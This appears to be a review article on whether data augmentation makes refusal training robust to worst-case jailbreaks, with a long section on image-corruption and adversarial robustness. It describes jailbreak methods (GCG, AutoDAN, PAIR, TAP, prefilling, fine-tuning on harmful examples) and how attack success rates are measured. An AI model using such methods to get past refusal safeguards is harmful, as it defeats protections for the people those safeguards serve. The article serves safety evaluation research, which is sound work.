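# Does augmentation-based safety training hold up against worst-case adversaries?

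## Average failures, worst-case failures and how refusal training is tested

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and fine-tune the model on these pairs, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. Users can often get the harmful answer anyway by rewording the request, surrounding it with other text or controlling how the answer begins. Researchers call an input or intervention that gets past refusal training a jailbreak.

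A common remedy is data augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of the training examples so that the model learns to refuse those too. How well this protects the model depends on whether the alterations it later meets are random or chosen by an adversary. Average-case robustness is how often a model behaves correctly when its inputs change at random, according to some stated distribution. Worst-case robustness is how often it behaves correctly when an adversary picks the most damaging change allowed. In image recognition, augmentation helped far more against random corruption than against an adversary. Researchers have to test whether refusal training shows the same gap, and the answer depends heavily on how they run the tests.

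### How a model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At step t, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), which depends on the request x and the tokens already in the answer. It then draws one token and appends it to the answer. Most systems draw at random according to these probabilities, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the first few words of an answer influence the rest.

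Refusal training shifts these probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written refusals, token by token. In a later stage, usually some form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The resulting refusals can all start in much the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on 330 harmful instructions and found that 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The usual training data contain no refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer, because people do not naturally write them. Qi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning does not solve this problem either, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so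 it receives no penalty for what it would have written next.

Augmentation fills gaps like this one with training examples made from a recipe. The recipe may reword the request, wrap it in known jailbreak text, or supply an answer that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Developers set the recipe in advance, without searching for inputs on which the current model fails.

### Two training objectives

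In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) write the two approaches in the same notation. Let x be an input, y the correct response, h the model, δ an alteration, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the model's response gets worse.

| Data augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Choose h to minimise the average, over examples (x, y), of: **the average of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) over δ drawn from a fixed distribution r** | Choose h to minimise the average, over examples (x, y), of: **the largest value of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) over all δ in an allowed set Δ** |

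The notation x + δ comes from images, where it means adding small numbers to the pixels. For text, it stands for the request after somebody rewords or adds to it.

Both objectives average over examples and differ only in the inner step. Augmentation draws alterations at random from r. Adversarial training searches for the alteration that most increases the current model's loss, and repeats the search for every example as the model changes. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) credits this objective to Madry and colleagues, whose method starts from a picture and alters it in small steps that increase the loss. The search isn't guaranteed to find the true maximum, so even adversarial training only approximates the worst case. Robey and colleagues describe adversarial training as overly conservative, since it tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The closest counterpart in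 a language model is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) starts from a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, in which the added example is always the most confusing one. Both methods add altered examples, but adversarial training searches the current model for failures and keeps finding new ones as training removes the old, which a fixed augmentation recipe does not do. Researchers have since adapted adversarial training to language models.

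A low average failure rate doesn't rule out a high worst-case rate. If a request has 10,000 equally likely alterations and one of them breaks the model, the average failure rate is 0.01% and the worst-case failure rate is 100%. However, a model that withstands the worst alteration also withstands random ones, because an average can't exceed the maximum.

The gap is wider for text than this example suggests. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, an attacker could append more than 10⁸⁹ possible twenty-token strings to a request. The augmentation objective weights each string by its probability, so a failure that occurs once in a billion draws contributes a billionth of its loss, and removing it barely lowers the training objective. Robey and colleagues cite evidence from image models that low-volume regions of the input space account for the prevalence of adversarial examples. They propose a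 compromise in which the model must handle all but a small share ρ of alterations. That may be a sensible target for a system facing bad weather or noisy sensors, but an adversary would deliberately choose alterations from the share the model need not handle.

### What a rare failure costs an attacker

Average-case gains still help, because a rarer failure takes longer to find. Suppose a random alteration breaks the model with chance p and the attacker keeps drawing new ones. The chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 90% chance of success requires ln(0.1)/ln(1 − p) tries, rounded up. That is 22 tries at p = 10%, 230 at p = 1%, and 2,302 at p = 0.1%. Cutting the average failure rate a hundredfold therefore means that blind search needs about a hundred times as many tries. This could be enough to stop someone typing by hand, but it would only slow down a script that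 sends queries all night.

The formula assumes that tries are independent and that p stays the same throughout. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and warn that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of differing difficulty. For example, if p is 10% for every request in a set, 22 tries at each will break about 90% of them. If p averages 10% because one request in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do, only 10% will break, however many tries are made.

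Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) saw something close to this in practice in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sampled answers from two Llama 2 models to 100 harmful requests under 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under nearly all the settings. The rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one. So an attacker who tries many times can have very different chances of success against two configurations with the same average.

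The other assumption fails whenever an attacker learns from failed tries. A lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, so an attacker who guesses at random has p = 0.1% per try and needs 2,302 tries for a 90% chance of opening it. If each dial clicks on its correct digit, an attacker who can hear the clicks needs at most 30 tries. That is only eight more than the 22 random tries needed for a 90% chance against a lock with p = 10%, even though p is a hundred times lower.

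An attacker can learn from a language model's near misses, such as a hesitant refusal or a rise in the probability of an agreeing first word. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) measured the value of such feedback at OpenAI. They gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries and compared independent tries with sequential ones, in which the attacker could see earlier results. The sequential attacker succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and its advantage grew as that number increased. The attacker's task was to make a model break a higher-priority instruction rather than answer a harmful request, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to refusals.

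Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways, which makes current gradient-based attacks on text unreliable. Researchers therefore need to measure, for each defence, how much of the average-case gain guided search can erase.

### Threat models and attack families

A threat model states what the attacker may see, change and spend. Three levels of access cover most tests of refusal training.

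An attacker with prompt-only access writes requests and reads replies, as an ordinary user does. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a stronger attacker who also receives the model's output scores, which are the probabilities it assigns to tokens.

An attacker who controls the answer's opening writes its first words, and the model continues from there. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, has this control. Some commercial services have also offered it, and in 2024 Qi and colleagues cited Anthropic's interface for Claude as an example.

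An attacker with gradient access holds the model's parameters and can calculate how each small change to the input would change the probability of a chosen answer. Open weights give attackers this access and also let them retrain the model. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, six training steps on a set of 100 harmful examples raised the harmful share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Neither training objective above describes this attack, because it changes the model rather than the input.

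The attacks that recur in the literature differ mainly in how they search:

- **GCG** (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appends a short string of tokens to the request and uses gradients to choose token swaps that make an agreeing answer more likely.
- **AutoDAN** breeds a population of jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, keeping those that make a compliant answer most probable; it needs the model's output scores.
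- **PAIR** (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses a second language model to rewrite the request after reading each reply, and needs only text.
- **TAP** (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) also relies on an attacking model, but explores several rewrites at each step and drops the weak branches.
- **Prefilling** supplies the opening of the answer and lets the model continue.
- **Attackers trained by reinforcement learning** are language models that receive a reward when an attack works and adjust their own parameters accordingly; GPT-Red is one.

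Any of these can serve as a static attack or an adaptive one. In a static test, researchers run a fixed set of attack inputs, often taken from an earlier paper, against a new defence. In an adaptive test, they design or optimise the attack against that particular defence. A static test is much closer to an average-case measurement, even when every prompt in it was originally a worst-case attack on an older model.

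Attacks with more access to a model do not always need less computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counted the arithmetic operations that different attacks used before half of the requests in a benchmark had succeeded. Against the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request, PAIR about 39 trillion, and a set of ready-made templates about 23 trillion. GCG needs so many because it tries many candidate strings at every step. According to Nasr and colleagues, the standard set-up runs 500 steps with 512 queries each to produce a string of twenty tokens. A defence that stops GCG on a small compute budget might therefore still fail against a less compute-intensive attack on the same budget.

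### How to read an attack success rate

Most results in this field are reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. ASR counts requests rather than attempts, so if an attacker may try 100 times per request and one try works, the request counts as a full success. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed.

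Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which a method that varies a model's sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, while GCG had one final answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the two figures measure different things. Simply repeating a request can be a strong attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. With one answer per request, their strictest judge found no successes. With 100 answers per request at an ordinary temperature, it found at least one success for half of the requests.

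A fair test gives the unaltered request as many tries as the attack. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tests 23 prefilling strategies with five variants each, and its baseline repeats the plain request 115 times to match. The paper reports two success rates. The first is the share of requests on which at least one strategy works, and the second is the share on which the single best strategy works. The first is always at least as high as the second, and it comes closer to what a determined attacker would achieve.

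Tests of refusal training also need a way to decide which answers are harmful. Human reading is slow, so most studies use an automatic judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. The choice of judge can affect the results more than anything else. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, 96.0% succeeded according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% succeeded according to a language-model judge that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of the 50 final answers they reviewed from one model, 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

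Chouldechova and colleagues show that if an attack's true success rate is α, its expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. False positives accumulate over many attempts. A judge with an FPR of 5%, shown 50 harmless answers to the same request, will flag at least one of them 92% of the time if its errors are independent. An attack can therefore score above 90% against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

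*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such errors are common. It compared widely used judges with 6,642 human labels for answers that various attacks had produced, and found that the judges agreed with the humans little more often than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR, which samples large numbers of answers, ranked last after correction for false positives. However, the humans labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the easy cases, especially plain refusals, were missing. The finding is therefore better evidence of how far to trust a reported success than of how judges perform on all answers.

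The choice of requests also affects the ASR, though less obviously. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large published evaluation and found questions such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests filed under prohibited political activity, they judged that only one clearly broke the policy. Answering such questions raises a model's ASR even though it isn't unsafe, and training the model to refuse them would lower the ASR but make the model worse.

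### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

Judge errors and badly chosen requests can push an ASR above the truth. Once researchers have dealt with those, the worst-case failure rate for a given set of requests and threat model is at least as high as the measured ASR, and possibly much higher. This is because a genuine success proves that a damaging alteration exists for that request, while a failure proves only that this attack, with this budget, did not find one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) treats the ASR as an estimate of vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks. It also proves an upper bound on vulnerability, but only for small, localised changes to the input and systems that return a discrete decision, which leaves out most jailbreaks.

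Nasr and colleagues write that "empirical evaluations cannot prove that a defense is robust". At best, a test can show that a strong attack failed. The result's value depends mainly on how strong the attack was, so a low ASR from a static test is weak evidence of robustness. People keep finding jailbreaks that automated searches miss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies.

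A model can pass every test prompt and still fail against an attacker. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful replies to 520 independent test prompts, the number in one popular benchmark. With 95% confidence, its true failure rate on prompts from the same distribution is below 0.57%. At a rate of 0.57%, an attacker drawing prompts at random from that distribution would need about 400 tries for a 90% chance of a harmful reply. Kaur also shows that the test result puts no limit on the failure rate for prompts from a different distribution unless something is known about how the two distributions relate.

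## Image corruptions: large average gains, small adversarial gains

Average-case and worst-case robustness can be compared more cleanly in image classifiers than in language models, because each picture has one correct label and nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Researchers can measure a classifier's accuracy on randomly corrupted pictures, then let an adversary alter the same pictures and measure it again. Augmentation improves accuracy on the first test, and how much of that gain carries over to the second depends on how much the adversary may change the pictures.

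### Measuring average-case robustness

Most of these experiments use two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten categories, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has about 1.2 million larger pictures in 1,000 categories. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced corrupted test sets made from both, called CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. They include 15 types of corruption from four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, so there are 75 corrupted versions of every picture. A program generates them without using the classifier being tested. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier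 handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

The standard score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE). Let E(s, c) be a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error for c is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet],

where AlexNet is an older image classifier that serves as a yardstick. The mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. The division makes easy and hard corruptions count more equally. Studies of CIFAR-10-C often report the plain average error instead, or divide by a different baseline, so an mCE from one paper may not be comparable with an mCE from another.

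### How AugMix works

Training on a particular corruption tends to teach a network that corruption and little else. Varied alterations should help more, but applying many operations in a row soon makes a picture unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, get variety without this damage by blending several lightly altered copies. For each training picture, the method works as follows:

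1. Make three copies. Put each through a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels, each at a random strength.
2. Blend the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to one.
3. Blend the outcome with the original picture in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the whole process to get a second altered picture.

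The network then predicts a label for the original and for both altered pictures. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one per category. Call them p₀, p₁ and p₂, and let M be their average. Training minimises

ℓ(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂), where JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original picture with its correct label y. The second is a consistency loss, weighted by λ. KL(p‖M) is the sum of p · ln(p/M) over all categories, which measures how far a prediction p is from the average M. Suppose the only categories are cat and dog, and the network gives "cat" 90% for the original and the first altered picture but 30% for the second. Then M gives "cat" 70%, and JS is about 0.19. If all three predictions agreed, JS would be zero. The consistency loss doesn't use the correct label and only pushes the three predictions together.

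The gains on random corruptions were large. Across four network designs, average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 29.0% to 12.5%, while error on clean images barely changed. On ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 fell from 80.6 to 68.4. Hendrycks and colleagues had excluded every training augmentation that overlapped with the benchmark's corruptions, including contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur.

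They also tested the method's parts separately on one network, which had an error of 26.9% on CIFAR-10-C after ordinary training. A single random chain of operations reduced this to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 14.7%. Blending without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Random variety therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the consistency loss adds about two points.

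### The same classifiers under attack

An adversary in image recognition usually has a budget that keeps the altered picture close to the original. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The attack uses the classifier's gradients to find the most damaging changes within the budget.

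*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) reports both kinds of test on the same classifiers. The training methods included AugMix and DeepAugment. DeepAugment passes pictures through image-to-image networks, such as one built to enlarge photographs, while randomly distorting the networks' internal values. The table gives the accuracy of the paper's ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10.

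| Training | Clean pictures | Random corruptions | Attack, ℓ∞ 1/255 | Attack, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Attack, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 91.2% | 70.6% | 17.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| AugMix | 96.1% | 87.7% | 42.3% | 7.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepAugment | 92.6% | 88.1% | 60.2% | 23.6% | 3.5% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 95.4% | 92.0% | 62.8% | 23.2% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial training (ℓ2) | 91.0% | 82.6% | 86.0% | 79.8% | 67.1% |

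AugMix cut errors on random corruptions by more than half, but its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack stayed near zero. The combined recipe classified 92% of corrupted images correctly but only 3% of attacked ones. The same recipe raised accuracy by 45 points against the weakest attack, but doubling that attack's perturbation budget removed most of the protection. The usual CIFAR-10 test allows a budget of 8/255, four times the largest ℓ∞ budget in the table.

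Even the gain at 1/255 did not recur on ImageNet. There, AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered the mCE from 82.4 to 70.1, but raised accuracy only from 0.2% to 0.4% under the 1/255 attack and from 15.4% to 16.1% under the ℓ2 attack.

### The frequency account

Adversarial training shows the reverse pattern in the table. It is far more accurate under attack than either augmentation recipe but makes more errors on random corruptions. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training did worse on CIFAR-10-C than even ordinary training. With the ordinarily trained classifier's mCE set to 100, AutoAugment, a learned mixture of picture transformations, scored 64, training with random Gaussian noise scored 98, and adversarial training scored 108.

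Adversarial training made the classifier worse as measured by mCE, although its average accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 77% to 81%. The two results differ because mCE compares errors as ratios. On frosted-glass blur, adversarial training cut the error from 43% to 20%, a ratio of 0.46. On brightness changes, which the ordinary classifier handled well, the error rose from 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.6. So adversarial training helps against many random corruptions, but it harms performance on others and helped less overall than a varied augmentation recipe.

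This is consistent with the rule that a model which withstands the worst alteration also withstands random ones, because the rule covers only alterations in the set the adversary could search. Heavy fog changes a picture far more than 8/255 per colour value, so adversarial training offers no guarantee against it.

Yin and colleagues explain these trade-offs through spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies forming broad areas of light and shade and high frequencies forming fine detail. Noise contains relatively more high frequencies than natural pictures do, and blur also affects mainly high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes affect mainly low ones. Yin and colleagues tested each classifier by adding one wave at a time to the test pictures, always at the same strength, and recording the error rate. The ordinary classifier was highly sensitive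 to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made it much more resistant to high-frequency waves but slightly less resistant to the lowest ones. This fits the benchmark results, in which noise training raised accuracy on one type of noise from 68% to 92% but lowered it on contrast changes from 82% to 57%.

This account does not fit every result. When Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of the content in natural images is at low frequencies.

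Filtering out certain frequencies is also not a simple defence against an adversary. Attacks on ordinary classifiers tend to use high frequencies, so several researchers proposed removing these with JPEG compression. Yin and colleagues argue that this should not work, because the ordinary classifier is weak at almost every frequency and an adversary could search the low ones instead. After adversarial training, the attacks that still succeeded did shift towards lower frequencies.

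### Corruptions unlike the training recipe

An augmentation recipe that excludes the benchmark's corruptions can still include operations that look like them. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) point out that several overlaid copies of a picture, each shifted slightly, look much like motion blur. Classifiers they trained on such geometric changes did much better on motion blur than an ordinary classifier, though they had never trained on it. Training on colour changes did not produce this gain.

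To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues start with a network trained on ordinary pictures and use the values in its last hidden layer as a description of each picture. They apply a transformation t to a sample of pictures and average the change in this description, which gives a vector f(t). The distance between an augmentation recipe and a corruption is then

MSD = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖ over sampled augmentations a,

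where the average runs over random instances c of the corruption. They call this the minimal sample distance. It depends on the closest single augmentation because a classifier can learn from rare examples. In one test, they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it. Comparing the average augmentation with the average corruption would have missed this.

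They then trained classifiers with 512 different recipes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, distance and error had a rank correlation above 0.6, so a smaller distance tended to mean a lower error. This suggests that some of the published gains come from recipes resembling the benchmark.

Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in the original benchmark. They set the severities so that an ordinary classifier had about the same error on the new set as on the old one (27.1% and 27.0% on CIFAR-10). AugMix's error rose from 11.1% on the old set to 16.0% on the new one, so it kept about 70% of its advantage over the ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, the gain from Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to random square patches, shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. Five strong models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so it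 is unlikely that the new corruptions are simply harder.

None of this involved an adversary, because Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection method before they saw how any recipe performed. But their results show what a very limited adversary could do. On the new ImageNet set, AugMix and DeepAugment together had an average error of 48.3%. An adversary who could only pick the type of corruption would choose inverse sparkles and raise the error to 74.3%. Against the ordinary classifier, the best choice would raise the error from 57.7% to 84.7%. The recipe helped about as much against the worst of the ten corruption types as it did on average. The near-total failures in the tests by Calian and colleagues, by contrast, came from adversaries who could search an enormous number of small pixel changes.

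### The argument that both kinds of error are one problem

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a geometric argument to show why random and adversarial errors do not need separate explanations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value moves the point by about σ√3072, which is 5.54 when σ = 0.1.

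Suppose that every misclassified point lies beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the picture. A noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the noise moves it more than d in that one direction. Movement in any single direction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Rearranging gives

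d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If 1% of noisy copies fail at σ = 0.1, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is d = 0.23. A typical noisy copy is about 24 times farther away, because random noise spreads the change over thousands of directions, while an adversary can make the whole change in one direction.

Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors to most test pictures were about as far away as the formula predicts. They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. If a share μ of noisy pictures fails, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary achieves this maximum. The inequality applies to noisy pictures, so it doesn't strictly limit the distance from a clean picture to the nearest error.

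The same formula helps explain why large average gains can coexist with small adversarial ones. Halving the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.5% increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.26. Increasing that distance to 0.5, the ℓ2 budget in the table above, would require an error rate of about three in ten million. Errors in noise and adversarial errors may well be the same problem, but augmentation would have to remove almost all errors in noise before it helped much against an adversary.

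Ford and colleagues report that training on Gaussian noise "moderately improves adversarial robustness", though less than adversarial training does. Classifiers trained this way still made many errors on new noisy images. One trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Ford and colleagues recommend testing proposed defences on noisy images as a quick check, because several defences that stronger attacks had already broken showed no improvement on noisy images either.

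The link does not always hold. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained classifier withstood small changes to the images but was less accurate on noisy images than an ordinary classifier (78.2% against 96.9%). Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

### Augmentation combined with a search

Augmentation has improved worst-case accuracy much more when researchers combined it with a search for failures. Calian and colleagues did this with AdversarialAugment, a modified version of DeepAugment. Both methods alter pictures by distorting an image-to-image network, but AdversarialAugment uses gradients to find the distortion that most increases the classifier's loss. It limits the size of the distortion so that the pictures stay recognisable. This is adversarial training with a different set of allowed alterations.

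Adding AdversarialAugment to AugMix and DeepAugment on CIFAR-10 barely changed accuracy on random corruptions, which went from 92.0% to 92.2%, but it raised accuracy from 23% to 50% under the ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 and from 3% to 19% under the ℓ2 attack. On ImageNet, it lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) from 70.1 to 64.3 and raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 16% to 35%. The classifiers had never trained on direct pixel changes, so some protection carried over from one kind of alteration to another. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was still well short of the 67% that adversarial training achieved.

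The result also depended on the image-to-image network. The figures above come from a network designed to enlarge pictures. With a network designed to compress them, accuracy on CIFAR-10's random corruptions fell to 80%, and the search gave almost no benefit under the ℓ2 attack. Calian and colleagues suspect that this network blurred the small pictures too much.

Another approach keeps the ordinary pixel search but uses augmentation to vary its starting pictures. In early attempts, augmentations beyond simple cropping did not help. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* attributes this to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training pictures but starts to fall on the test pictures. The paper combined augmentation with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's parameters over training. The most effective augmentation was CutMix,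 which replaces part of one picture with part of another. With the largest network, it raised accuracy under attack from 57.14% to 60.07% at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

On a smaller network trained with adversarial training and weight averaging, accuracy under attack was 49.7% without augmentation, 54.4% with random cropping, and 57.5% with CutMix. CutMix prevented robust overfitting, so versions of the network saved at different points in training were about equally accurate, but they made different mistakes. Of 10,000 test pictures, each of three versions got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right. Averaging the versions' parameters works somewhat like taking a vote among them.

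Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) got a larger gain from artificial pictures in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. They added pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that was trained only on CIFAR-10's training pictures. Accuracy under attack reached 63.58%, or 64.20% with CutMix as well. The best earlier model reached 65.87%, but it was trained with extra real photographs. In all these experiments, training still included a search for a damaging change to each picture, and augmentation made the pictures more varied.

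Later models have improved on these scores. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with a standard combination of four attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 was 75.28% accurate under attack and 93.6% accurate on clean images. When Bunzel compiled the figures, the 98 models in that category dated from 2018 to 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place to a different model with the same architecture.

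Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean pictures than the same or closely related architectures with ordinary training. Even the best of these robust models misclassified about a quarter of the test pictures under attack, while the classifier that Calian and colleagues trained with AugMix and DeepAugment in 2021 misclassified only 8% of randomly corrupted ones.

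## Rotated and shifted images: random changes against searched changes

The pixel attacks in the previous section used changes that the augmentation recipes never contained. The classifiers may have done poorly because they had not trained on those kinds of changes, or because training on random draws gives little protection even against an adversary who searches the same set of changes. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested these explanations separately in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They fixed a small set of rotations and shifts, then compared classifiers trained on random draws from it with classifiers trained on the worst of several draws.

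### The alterations and the search

Each alteration combines a rotation of up to 30° in either direction with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. Black pixels fill the space left empty.

An adversary who rotates and shifts a picture chooses only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, and so can try nearly every combination. Engstrom and colleagues used a grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which gives 775 versions of every picture. A picture counts as correct only if the classifier labels all 775 versions correctly. The attack requires only the classifier's predictions, not its gradients.

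A grid could miss damaging rotations and shifts between its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) tested this with a grid of 7,500 points over the same ranges, and accuracy fell only slightly. The 775-point grid is therefore close to a true worst case, which is rare in this field.

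Random augmentation draws one alteration uniformly from the set each time a picture comes up in training. Worst-of-10 training draws ten in the same way, computes the loss on each, and trains on the one with the highest loss. This is a rough form of adversarial training that uses the worst of ten random draws in place of the worst alteration in the whole set. Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

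| Dataset | Training | Unaltered pictures | One random alteration | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Random augmentation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
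| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

### What random augmentation gained

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by 56 points and accuracy on randomly altered images by 30 points. The paper's introduction calls the worst-case gain on CIFAR-10 marginal, which does not fit its own results. The augmented classifier still got 41% of images wrong under the grid search, compared with 9% after one random alteration. On MNIST, the gap between the two error rates almost closed.

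On ImageNet, augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. This may be partly because standard ImageNet training already includes random cropping, which is a form of augmentation. Worst-case accuracy was 16.5% without cropping, and cropping nearly doubled it.

The ImageNet comparison is also harder to interpret than the other two. Random augmentation lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten points, while worst-of-10 training did not lower it. The worst-of-10 classifier was more accurate even on random alterations, which are what random augmentation trains for. Some of its 20-point lead under the grid search may therefore come from its being a better classifier overall. But this can't explain most of the lead, because the search cut the augmented classifier's accuracy on altered pictures by about half, from 68.6% to 32.9%, and the worst-of-10 classifier's by just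 over a quarter.

### Searching inside the training set of alterations

Every rotation and shift in the grid lies within the range that random augmentation sampled from during training. The remaining failures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came from the adversary's search within that range.

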